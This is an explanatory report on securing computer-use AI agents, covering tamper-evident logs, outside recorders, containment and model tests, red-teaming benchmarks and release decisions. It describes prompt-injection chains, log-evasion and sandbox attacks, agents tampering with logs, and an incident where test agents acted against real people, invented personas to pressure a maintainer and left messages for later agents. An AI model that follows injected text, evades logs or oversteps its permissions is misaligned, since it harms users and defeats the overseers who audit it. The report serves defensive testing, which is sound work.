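A laptop may be offline for hours, with no way to reach an anchor. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method for protecting entries during such periods. An earlier version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps, which in simplified form are:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A₀.
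2. For each entry j, the logging machine computes a chain value Yⱼ and a message authentication code, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). This code is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.
3. The logging machine computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

An attacker who takes over after entry t finds only the key Aₜ₊₁. H can't practically be reversed, so the attacker can't recover earlier keys or forge codes for earlier entries. The trusted machine still has A₀ and can use it to compute every key and check the whole log. An attacker can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact. If the attacker breaks in before the logging machine erases the current key, the latest entry is exposed.

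Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls what it logs from then on, and that cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them. Where a fast, reliable connection exists, they recommend simply sending each entry to the trusted machine. Most computer-use agents already need a connection to reach their model, so immediate copying should be the main protection. Evolving keys are useful when the connection drops or the model runs on the laptop.

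### Airlock

All these methods protect records after the recorder has written them, so an attacker who controls the recorder can still invent new records or omit them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the recorder out of the agent's reach. It cites audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

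Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer's own operating system. It works as follows:

1. The agent and its tools run in the first machine, which has no usable disk or network connection of its own.
2. Every request for a file or connection goes to the second machine, the Airlock machine, which checks it against the user's policy and carries it out if the policy allows.
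3. The Airlock machine records the policies it loads, its decisions on files, each connection the agent opens and all traffic that leaves the device.
4. It chains the records and, every two seconds by default, sends them with a fingerprint to Azure Confidential Ledger, an online service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
5. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record. File operations don't wait.

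Even when nothing happens, the Airlock machine writes a record every ten seconds, so an inspector can tell an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped.

An attacker who takes over the agent's machine, including its kernel, can't reach the log. If the attacker also takes over the Airlock machine, everything already in the ledger stays intact. The attacker could hide only the last few seconds of file operations, name lookups and unencrypted web requests, but could falsify anything recorded from then on. Each ledger entry holds at most 8 KB, so after a burst of activity it may contain only a count of the records that didn't fit.

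The design assumes that the processor, its firmware and the software in the Airlock machine work correctly, that the user has chosen sensible policies, and that the ledger never alters an entry. Its guarantees do not cover physical attacks or misuse of permitted services. Microsoft runs the ledger, so a buyer who wants evidence for a dispute with Microsoft would need one run by someone else.

On 12 agent tasks, repeated six times each, the log increased the average time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or 4%. Nearly all of the delay came from connections waiting for the ledger. No commercial processor with the required Arm features was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates them. The delay on real hardware could differ, though they expect it to be smaller.

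Airlock covers only part of what a desktop agent's audit log needs. It records files and connections but not clicks or incoming traffic, so its log would lack the text of a malicious web page. The agent loop has that text, but in Airlock the loop runs in the untrusted machine, where an attacker could falsify what it reports. A specification should therefore require each record to show which component supplied each field. Investigators can then rely on the recorder for what left the machine, and treat the loop's records of what the agent read as useful but less certain.

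> Software outside the agent's environment writes the log, and nothing inside that environment can change, delete or hold back its records. The product chains the records and copies them at least once a minute to a service of the buyer's choice that never alters old entries. An action that needs the user's permission waits until that service holds a record of the decision. If recording or copying stops, actions that need permission stop too.

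The tester first takes administrator rights in the agent's environment and tries to edit the log and stop the recorder. Both attempts must fail. The tester then gets full access to the local log and makes five changes, each on a fresh copy: altering one amount, deleting one record, swapping two records, cutting off the last ten minutes, and rewriting the entire chain after changing a record. The vendor's checking tool must detect all five. Finally, the tester disconnects the outside service and approves an email, which must not go out until the connection is restored.

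### What a correct log can miss

A theft can look like an authorised call even in a log that nobody has altered. In the Files API attack on Cowork, a log that listed only host names would have shown a permitted connection to Anthropic, so the target field has to include the account. If the log records both the account and the poisoned text, an investigator can reconstruct the theft, but someone has to suspect it first. Automatic monitoring may not detect it. Eykholt and colleagues report that in one of the IBM penetration tests, existing monitoring systems didn't flag malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

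A virtual machine makes monitoring even harder. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork found that their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as a single process. Anthropic responded by providing event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but conceded that this was not live monitoring.

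Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream of events to a company's own server. The events cover every tool call, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved it or existing permissions did. A shared label connects everything that followed from one prompt. For a reader of this log, though, the default settings leave large gaps:

- Only Team and Enterprise plans have the stream, and it sends nothing until an administrator enters a server address. On a personal plan, the designer would have no such record.
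- Current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs, including the paths of the files Claude reads, unless the company switches them on.
- According to Anthropic, the sequence number starts again when a session resumes, so a missing number is not a reliable sign of a missing record.

Companies on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve full transcripts from Anthropic's servers through a beta feature announced in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. An attacker on the user's computer cannot reach these copies.

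Both sources still rely on the product to report on itself. Microsoft lets companies install its Defender sensor inside the cloud PCs it rents out for agents, so they can monitor the programs there independently. But an attacker with administrator rights could try to disable the sensor. A recorder outside the machine captures less but is much harder to reach, and every file or message that leaves the machine has to pass through it. A specification should require the outside recorder and let companies add a sensor inside.

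### Storage

Screenshots account for nearly all the storage a log needs. In a hypothetical example, an agent acts once every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, for eight hours a day over six months (about 130 working days). Each screenshot takes 300 KB and each text record takes 2 KB.

| What the product keeps | Per hour | Per day | Over 130 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screenshot for every action | 216 MB | 1.7 GB | 225 GB |
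| Text records only | 1.4 MB | 11.5 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Text for six months, screenshots for 30 days | 217 MB | 1.7 GB | About 40 GB at most |

A company server could easily hold 225 GB, but that would fill a large part of many laptops, and uploading 1.7 GB a day might be difficult on a slow connection. Text records alone take little space and are easy to copy. They are enough when the agent works through connectors, but when it clicks a button, a screenshot may be the only evidence of the button's label.

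Keeping text for longer than screenshots is a reasonable compromise. If the accountant asked after two months, the screenshots would be gone, but the text would still show the hidden instruction and the agent typing 840. The product can also send only text records and screenshot fingerprints to the outside service. An attacker could then delete a screenshot from the laptop but couldn't replace it with a false one.

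### Privacy, access and retention

A log this detailed is worth stealing, because by the end of the receipts task it holds the text of forty private documents and pictures of many of them. The agent's separate desktop keeps most unrelated material out of the log, and the pause in screen capture during sign-in keeps out her password.

Settings that limit the content of logs don't remove everything private. Anthropic warns that Cowork's events always include the user's email address and the paths of connected folders. A folder name alone can reveal an illness or a divorce. Anthropic also warns that an error message may repeat part of the request that caused it.

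The designer should be able to read her own log in plain language. Deciding who else may read it is harder. One of Microsoft's Windows principles is that only the owner an agent acts for should have special access to it, not administrators. At a company, that would prevent an investigation when the owner is the suspect. A compromise is to let the security team see times, actions and results, but require a second person's approval before anyone opens the contents. Schneier and Kelsey's method can enforce this division because it encrypts each entry under its own key, and the trusted machine controls which keys a reader receives.

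The agent should not be able to read the log, because doing so would give it the contents of earlier tasks. Because the log stores attackers' instructions word for word, a company that uses another agent to search it should run that agent without network access or credentials.

A log can erase private contents when their retention period ends and still keep a chain that reveals every deletion. Kodathala encrypts the private contents and erases them when they expire, but leaves the rows of the chain in place. The chain has to use fingerprints of the encrypted contents, not the originals. Otherwise, someone holding the fingerprint of an amount could try every sum up to £10,000 to the penny, a million possibilities, and find the right one within seconds. An outside service that never deletes anything should hold contents only in encrypted form, so that erasing the key makes them unreadable there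 too.

The drafter chooses how long to retain the logs, except where a law sets a minimum, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The figures below match the storage example.

The log covers only what the agent saw and did, and never contains a password. The user can read the records of her own tasks. Anyone else needs a second person's approval to see their contents, and the log records each viewing. The agent cannot read the log. The product makes screenshots unreadable after 30 days and all other contents after six months, unless the user or an open investigation requires them for longer. The chain still passes its check after contents become unreadable.

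The tester displays one marked phrase on the user's desktop, types another as a password while screen capture is paused, and puts a third in a receipt. Only the phrase from the receipt may appear in the log. A script in the agent's environment then tries to read the log, and an administrator acting alone tries to open its contents. Both attempts must fail. After moving the product's clock forward by 31 days and then by seven months, the tester looks for expired screenshots and text on the computer and at the outside service, and runs the chain check again.

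## Testing a specification against attacks

Most of the tests so far check one requirement with a script that issues forbidden commands. Such a test can show that nothing in the virtual machine can open the designer's tax return, but not how often a real model would look for it or whether an attacker could reach it through a series of permitted steps. To find out, testers have to attack the complete product. They also have to interpret the results carefully, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to security.

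### Turning a requirement into an attack

Each test needs an attack goal, meaning an event that happens only if the product has broken a requirement. "Leak the user's data" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether it happened. A machine can detect each of these events:

| Requirement | Attack goal | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the grants stay closed | A program reads the decoy tax return | A monitor in the operating system's kernel |
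| Data leaves only under a current network privilege | A marked phrase from a receipt reaches a test server | The test server |
| Email needs the user's approval | A test mailbox receives a message that nobody approved | The mail server |
| Nothing in the agent's environment can alter the log | A record differs from its outside copy | The outside service |

The tester then follows five steps:

1. Install the product with its default settings, add decoy files and test accounts, and save a snapshot of the whole machine.
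2. Start a monitor that the agent can't change.
3. Put the attack where the threat model allows it, such as in a receipt, and give the agent an ordinary task.
4. Stop the run when the goal event occurs or a time limit expires.
5. Record how far the attack got, restore the snapshot and repeat.

Restoring the snapshot keeps one run from affecting the next. An agent with stored memory might otherwise carry over part of a failed attack, or a warning about it. *SideKernel* (2026), which compares sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, does something similar on a smaller scale by giving each sandbox a fresh copy of the same template folder.

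Step 5 needs more detail than "success" or "failure". An attack can fail because the agent never opens the page that contains it, reads the text but ignores it, obeys it but is stopped by an enforced limit, or obeys it but makes a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. Ignoring the text is evidence of the model's resistance, and being stopped by a limit is evidence that the sandbox works. In the other two cases the attack failed by luck, and it may succeed against a more capable model.

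Agents also take different routes through the same task, so an attack placed at one fixed spot may reach one agent and miss another. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of agents on phones, therefore recommends placing the attack on the route each agent takes.

### A study of four agents

Pirch and colleagues used this kind of procedure in their May 2026 study of OpenClaw and three similar agents. They chose their attacks by comparing an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the software that runs the agent loop as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, and the model's context to memory. Operating systems have well-understood protections, so a tester can look for the equivalent of each one in an agent and attack the place where it should be. The comparison is weakest for the context, because it has no equivalent of the protection that lets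 a processor mark memory as data and never run it as code.

The four agents have different design priorities. OpenClaw is designed to have as many features as possible. IronClaw is a rewrite with security as its main goal, and Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and mostly kept the recommended settings, but they switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

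The researchers used eBPF to see what each agent actually did. This feature of the Linux kernel runs small monitoring programs whenever chosen events occur, such as a write to a file. It detects events immediately, so it catches even changes that the agent later undoes. They had to monitor the agent's main process and every program the agent started, including those that container software started under a different parent process.

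Of the 16 attacks, eleven came from a person the agent allowed to message it, and five came through a malicious skill. Each attack was tried up to three times and counted as successful if any trial succeeded. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of tool calls and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
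| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network limits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Log | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven attack tests, but four of the tests needed features that IronClaw lacked. IronClaw therefore failed 58% of the tests that applied to it, and Nanobot failed 47%. A vendor could lower its failure count by removing features, so a test report should give the number of tests that applied.

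Only two of 15 sandbox attacks succeeded against the three agents that had a sandbox. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's system prompt. The researchers attributed both to minor mistakes.

Limits on communication were much weaker. All four agents could be made to message a stranger, although their designs assume they reply only to people who write to them. Only NemoClaw blocked a request to fetch an arbitrary web address. Attempts to remove or evade log records succeeded in five of six applicable tests.

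The NemoClaw wrapper stopped five attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw, four on the sandbox and one on the network. Attacks that stayed inside the container still worked. One of these, in which one user reads another's secrets, succeeded on all four agents. It would affect a company whose staff share an agent, but not the designer, who is the only user of hers.

The study tested only direct attacks and left out longer chains, so a product that withstood all 16 attacks could still be insecure. Most of the attacks also require an attacker who can write to the agent, which is easier than hiding instructions in a receipt. The agents worked mainly through commands and messages, so the study provides little evidence about the dangers of clicking. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers, and newer versions may behave differently.

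### Model tests and containment tests

Pirch and colleagues ran the main study with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and then repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5 and unadapted attacks, the number of successes fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw.

None of the five sandbox attacks worked on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, even though OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default. The attacks failed because GPT-5.5 didn't carry them out, and nothing would have stopped a more obedient model. A tester who tried only GPT-5.5 would therefore have passed OpenClaw on sandboxing. In one IronClaw test, GPT-5.5 read another user's secret but gave the attacker only a redacted version. The attack counted as a failure, even though the limit on access hadn't kept the model from reading the secret.

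A specification therefore needs two kinds of test, with separate results:

| | Containment test | Model test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What an attacker could reach after taking over the agent | How often attacks change what the agent does |
| Who issues the commands | A script, or a model that obeys everything | The product's own model |
| Meaning of one success | The limit doesn't hold | The attack can work; the rate needs more trials |
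| Meaning of no successes | The limit held on the routes tested | The rate is probably below a bound that depends on the number of trials |
| When to repeat it | After changes to the product or operating system | After every change of model, and as attacks improve |

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, separates its results in this way. It also acknowledges that hostile text could still make an agent do something harmful that the task's policy allows. No containment test can rule out this kind of harm, such as an agent changing £84 to £840 in the receipts task.

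Model tests can include attacks whose goal is close to the user's own task, such as making the agent produce an incorrect result, but many don't. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared these attacks with conventional ones. On the AgentDojo benchmark, conventional attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. When the attacker aimed for an incorrect result, the rates were 13.7% and 3.4%. A product can therefore score very well against conventional attacks such as theft and still be quite easy to mislead about an amount.

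A model test should also record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an attack can disrupt the task without compromising the agent. *INFUSE* (2026), another prompt injection benchmark, reports that attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs. But the model completed 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% without one.

### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, skilled testers look for any way into a product and combine weaknesses as they find them. One of the two IBM tests from 2025 that Eykholt and colleagues described in May 2026 targeted an assistant that reads problem reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The attack on it had five stages:

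1. An outsider wrote a problem report with instructions hidden in its formatting. The page looked harmless, but the assistant received the raw text.
2. A developer tagged the report for the assistant to handle.
3. The assistant ran a permitted command, using a feature that starts other programs.
4. That program opened a connection from the assistant's container to the testers' server.
5. Through this connection, the testers reached cloud storage that held copies of customers' code.

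The development team had safeguards for several of these stages. It treated the developer's tag as consent to everything the assistant then did, kept a list of permitted commands, and relied on the company's existing cloud security. The test showed that a single attack could get past all three. A strict limit on outgoing connections would have stopped the attack at the fourth stage, regardless of what happened earlier.

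The assistant also posted detailed comments when an attack failed, and anyone could practise on their own repository. Testers should therefore get the same feedback a real attacker would, because withholding it makes a product look safer than it is.

The other system was a platform on which customers build agents. Its model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let customers run their own code without involving the model. The testers found data from earlier sessions in the containers' storage, which could have exposed one customer's files to another. Restoring a clean snapshot before every run would have hidden this leftover data, so at least one series of runs has to rely on the product's own clean-up.

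Two tests can't show how common such weaknesses are, and both systems may have changed since 2025. But the developers had followed stricter review processes than most open-source projects do, and the testers still found the same kinds of weakness.

### Desktop benchmarks

A benchmark allows less freedom than a penetration test, but its results are easier to compare. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that use a desktop and the web together. It connects a virtual machine to local copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, so a successful attack harms nobody. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment. Combining nine tasks, 24 attack goals and four ways of wording them gives 864 cases.

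In the main test, each agent started on the page with the malicious text and ran each case three times. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of the three runs. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator.

Operator often asked for confirmation, and the researchers calculated its figure by assuming that the user would then stop the attack. When they assumed that the user always agreed, the rate rose to 30.9%. The higher rate is probably closer to ordinary use, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused few dangerous commands.

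A low success rate can also hide an agent that obeyed and then got lost. On the forum, no agent managed to leak a file, although GPT-4o tried to in 88% of the cases where that was the goal. The researchers saw the effect of greater skill when they took 50 of the most successful cases and made agents start from the beginning of the task:

| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Operator, with an attentive user | 5 of 50 |
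| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reached the malicious text in 15 cases and failed to complete the attack in another seven. Opus 4.5 made far fewer such mistakes, so more attacks succeeded against it. Opus 4.6 did better by recognising attacks, which it did in all 25 cases where it stayed safe. These figures don't measure the risk in everyday use, because the researchers chose cases where attacks often succeeded.

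*OSGuard* (2026) fills another gap by testing for harm that arises in ordinary desktop tasks with no attacker present, such as the deletion of the Davidov family's photos. It builds on earlier benchmarks such as OS-Harm (2025), which covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour. Liao and colleagues object that OS-Harm uses a language model to judge the results, and that an injection can mislead the judge as well as the agent. The choice of judge does affect the measured success rate. On average across the models in *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while simple programmed checks found 15.4%. Specifications should preferably use goals that ordinary software can verify, like those at the start of this section.

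### A public competition

Fixed lists of attacks also go out of date as developers train their models to resist them. In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition for new attacks, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with NIST's AI centre, CAISI. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

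Each of the 41 scenarios contained a prepared conversation with one place where participants could insert text. They could see the conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack in its final reply to the user, which is a good reason not to use the agent's own report as evidence in a test.

Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the eight computer-use scenarios, 3.13% of attempts succeeded. Against Opus 4.5, 1.1% of attempts succeeded in these scenarios, compared with 0.6% in scenarios with ordinary tools.

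Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, or 35%, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of 0.5% by counting attempts instead. The success rate per attempt indicates how much work an attacker has to do. The share of scenarios is more useful for a specification because it indicates how many kinds of harm a persistent attacker can cause.

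The study's design biases the measured attack success rate in both directions. Participants knew much more about the conversation than most real attackers would, but they couldn't continue an attack over several turns. An attempt also counted as a failure if the participant never submitted it for judging. Most of the 13 models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all of them now have successors.

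After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testers who want attacks that work across models should therefore develop them against the most resistant model they can get. Some attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on, so testers should run each attack more than once.

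CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that evaluations must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on the complete agent software that companies ship. Buyers should learn more from that contest's results than from tests of bare models.

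### How many trials are enough

An attack that works 20% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing three times in a row, so a tester who stops after three trials will miss it about half the time. In general, n independent trials will miss an attack with success rate p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gives the highest success rate still compatible with n failed attacks and no successes. At 95% confidence, that rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is roughly 3/n once n reaches about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

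| Trials, all of them failures | Chance of missing a 20% attack | Chance of missing a 5% attack | Chance of missing a 1% attack | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% | 63% |
| 14 | 4% | 49% | 87% | 19% |
| 59 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 300 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 5% | 1% |

The successful attacks that Pirch and colleagues found are solid evidence, because one success is enough to prove that an attack can work. How much a failed attack shows depends on why it failed. If the monitor shows that the agent tried to open a file and the kernel refused, three failed trials are fairly convincing, since the kernel will normally refuse again. If the agent never tried, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 63%.

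The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the attacks that matter. Running one malicious receipt 300 times gives a good estimate for that receipt but almost no information about another. Running ten receipts 30 times each is better, but it still tests only ten attacks. A test report should give both the number of distinct attacks and the number of runs of each.

### Attackers who adapt

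An attacker who can try k times needs only one success. If every attempt were independent and had the same success rate p, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5%.

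The attackers did worse than the formula predicts, even though they learned from their failures. This may be because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If attacks succeed in 1.33% of attempts on 7.5% of the scenarios and never on the rest, the average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%, but after 100 attempts attackers have succeeded in only 5.5% of all scenarios. Rounding may also explain the gap. A rate reported as 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives between 4.9% and 13.9%. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the attacker's chances after 100 attempts are about 50 times better than after one, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

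Such figures change quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which describes the competition that produced the benchmark, reported attack success rates near 100% for every agent tested at the time.

Adapting an attack helps most against a model that has learned to resist familiar attacks, as Opus 4.8 had in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. *Conartist* reports that its adaptive attacks succeeded in 32% of cases on a new tool-use benchmark and 67% in RedTeamCUA's forum scenario, well above the best earlier method in both.

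An adaptive test is reproducible only if the specification fixes the attacker's resources. It should state the number of attempts per scenario, the time allowed, what the attacker knows about the product, and what feedback the attacker gets after a failed attempt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims also report the versions of the model and its surrounding software, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary. Without these details, a vendor could improve its score by giving the attacker less time.

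### Containing the test

A realistic test can itself cause harm, because it gives a capable agent a difficult goal and is sometimes run with the agent's safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such a case from July 2026. The institute was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

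In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

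The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but the design included an open internet connection, so the agents hadn't escaped from the sandbox by using it. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through the Tor anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI now plans to tighten network controls and monitor each test as it runs.

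A faulty prompt was part of the cause. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. Testers should still confirm that each task is solvable, or they may instead measure how an agent reacts to an impossible one.

The incident also made the runs less independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Restoring a virtual machine's snapshot doesn't undo changes made on the internet, so the statistics above apply only if the test environment is closed.

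Believing that it is closed isn't enough. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. It later counted a fourth. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. A test plan therefore needs a requirement of its own:

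> The agent's environment can reach only simulated services with invented users and data. The agent loop may also contact the model's provider. Before each run, a script in the agent's environment confirms that it can't reach an outside server. If anything in the environment tries to reach one during the run, software outside the environment blocks the traffic, stops the run and alerts a person.

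The tester checks the alarm with a script that tries to contact a server the tester owns. The run must stop, and the server must receive nothing.

Testers can't meet this requirement on their own premises when a product runs in the vendor's cloud. The vendor then has to supply a separate copy for testing, as happened with the GitHub assistant, which the IBM team attacked in an environment isolated from its customers. If the vendor refuses, testers can still try harmless attacks between test accounts, with the vendor's permission, but should leave out any attack that could reach another customer if it succeeded.

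## Deciding whether an agent is ready for wide deployment

Test results alone don't settle whether a vendor should release an agent. Few products will pass every test, and an agent that is safe enough for a thousand volunteers may not be safe enough for ten million subscribers. A specification therefore needs a release procedure that the vendor sets before anyone sees the results, so that a launch date can't influence which failures count against release.

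### The release procedure

1. Describe the release: the model, software version, connectors, default settings, permitted tasks and number of users. The decision applies only to this combination.
2. Run the containment tests. Failing an absolute requirement stops the release.
3. For any other failed requirement, fix the product or add a compensating limit, and test that limit too.
4. Run the model tests, estimate how many users attacks will affect each month, and compare the estimate with a ceiling chosen in advance.
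5. Test the stop control, revocation, incident reporting and updates.
6. Have someone with no responsibility for the launch date sign the results, and publish them.
7. Release the product to a small group. Widen the release only after a set period in which every limit held.

A requirement is absolute if nothing else in the product could make up for failing to meet it. The requirement to enforce limits outside the model is absolute because every other limit depends on it. These requirements are also absolute: the agent can't widen its own permissions, answer its own permission prompts, alter the log or see the user's passwords, and it must stop when the product can't enforce a limit.

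Vendors can meet some other requirements with a different safeguard. An agent that compares prices can't work from a fixed list of websites, but keeping private data out of its environment prevents the leak that the list is meant to stop. An agent that shares the user's desktop could run on a computer that holds nothing else.

A compensating limit has to prevent the same harm, work without the model's cooperation and be on by default. Warnings, user approval and a low attack success rate don't qualify. Neither does an optional setting such as Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It reduces the ways injected instructions can send data out of a conversation, but personal users have to find it and switch it on.

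Vendors can run the containment scripts themselves, because any buyer can repeat them and expose a false result. Model tests and penetration tests depend more on the tester's skill, so an outsider should run them. In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson calls this guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during model tests. The vendor usually pays the outside tester, who may hope to be hired again. Publishing the test plan with the results lets others judge whether the tests were too easy.

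Some changes to a product make earlier results unreliable:

| Change | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|
| New model | All model tests, and sandbox tests with any newly published escape methods |
| New connector, or a new action in an old one | Connector tests, including attacks that combine it with other connectors |
| Changed default | Every test that starts from a default installation |
| New version of the product or operating system | All containment tests |
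| Larger or different group of users | The estimate in step 4 |
| New kind of attack | Tests of the limits it targets |

These changes happen often. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. By 13 October, five weeks later, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) was describing a new set of Meta models for agents. A three-month approval process would always assess an outdated product, so most tests have to run automatically.

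### A conformance sheet for the receipts task

A conformance sheet records the decision on one page. The product and results below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Receipts agent 1.0, with exact versions of the model, virtual machine and operating system |
| Task | Read up to 100 PDFs, fill in one spreadsheet, send one email |
| Connectors | None |
| Users | 5,000 volunteers for 60 days |
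| Testers | The vendor for containment; an outside laboratory for everything else |
| Decision | Release to this group, with two compensating limits |
| Valid until | The next change that requires a retest, or six months |

| Requirement | Absolute? | Result | Compensating limit or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits hold against a script with administrator rights | Yes | Pass, 300 of 300 runs | An unknown flaw in the hypervisor |
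| No network access from the virtual machine | No | Pass | None found |
| Email goes only to the named recipient, after approval | Yes | Pass | The user may approve a wrong amount |
| Passwords and keys stay outside | Yes | Pass | None found |
| The user can restore changed files for 30 days | No | Fail for changes made through an application | Receipts are read-only, and only the product can replace the spreadsheet, after saving the old version |
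| The log reveals every alteration | Yes | Pass, all five kinds detected | The agent loop could misreport what the agent read |
| Ten hidden instructions, 30 runs each: tax return | Yes | Pass; the agent searched for it in seven runs and found nothing | None while the return is outside the shared folder |
| The same runs: false amounts | No | Fail; four false amounts, against a ceiling of one | A separate program reads each receipt's image and holds the email if an amount differs; no false amount was sent in 300 new runs |
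| Stop, revocation, reporting and updates | Yes | Pass; everything stopped within three seconds | An email already sent |

The designer could use this sheet to judge the product only for her receipts. If the vendor added a web browser, the network result would no longer apply and the whole argument about the tax return would need checking again. Even after 300 clean runs with the image check, the failure rate on those ten attacks could be as high as 1%, and the runs provide little evidence about other attacks. That risk is acceptable for 5,000 volunteers who know they are testing something, but it is a reason to start with them before releasing the product to millions of users.

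### What a small failure rate means for ten million users

Let N be the number of users, e the number of hostile encounters each user's agent has in a month, and p the share of those encounters in which the agent obeys the attacker. The expected number of compromises per month is

C = N × e × p

With 10 million users, one encounter each a month and an attack success rate of 0.1%, C is 10,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 10,000 a month. Each user's risk is about 1.2% a year, which might seem tolerable to that person, but the vendor would have 120,000 compromised agents a year.

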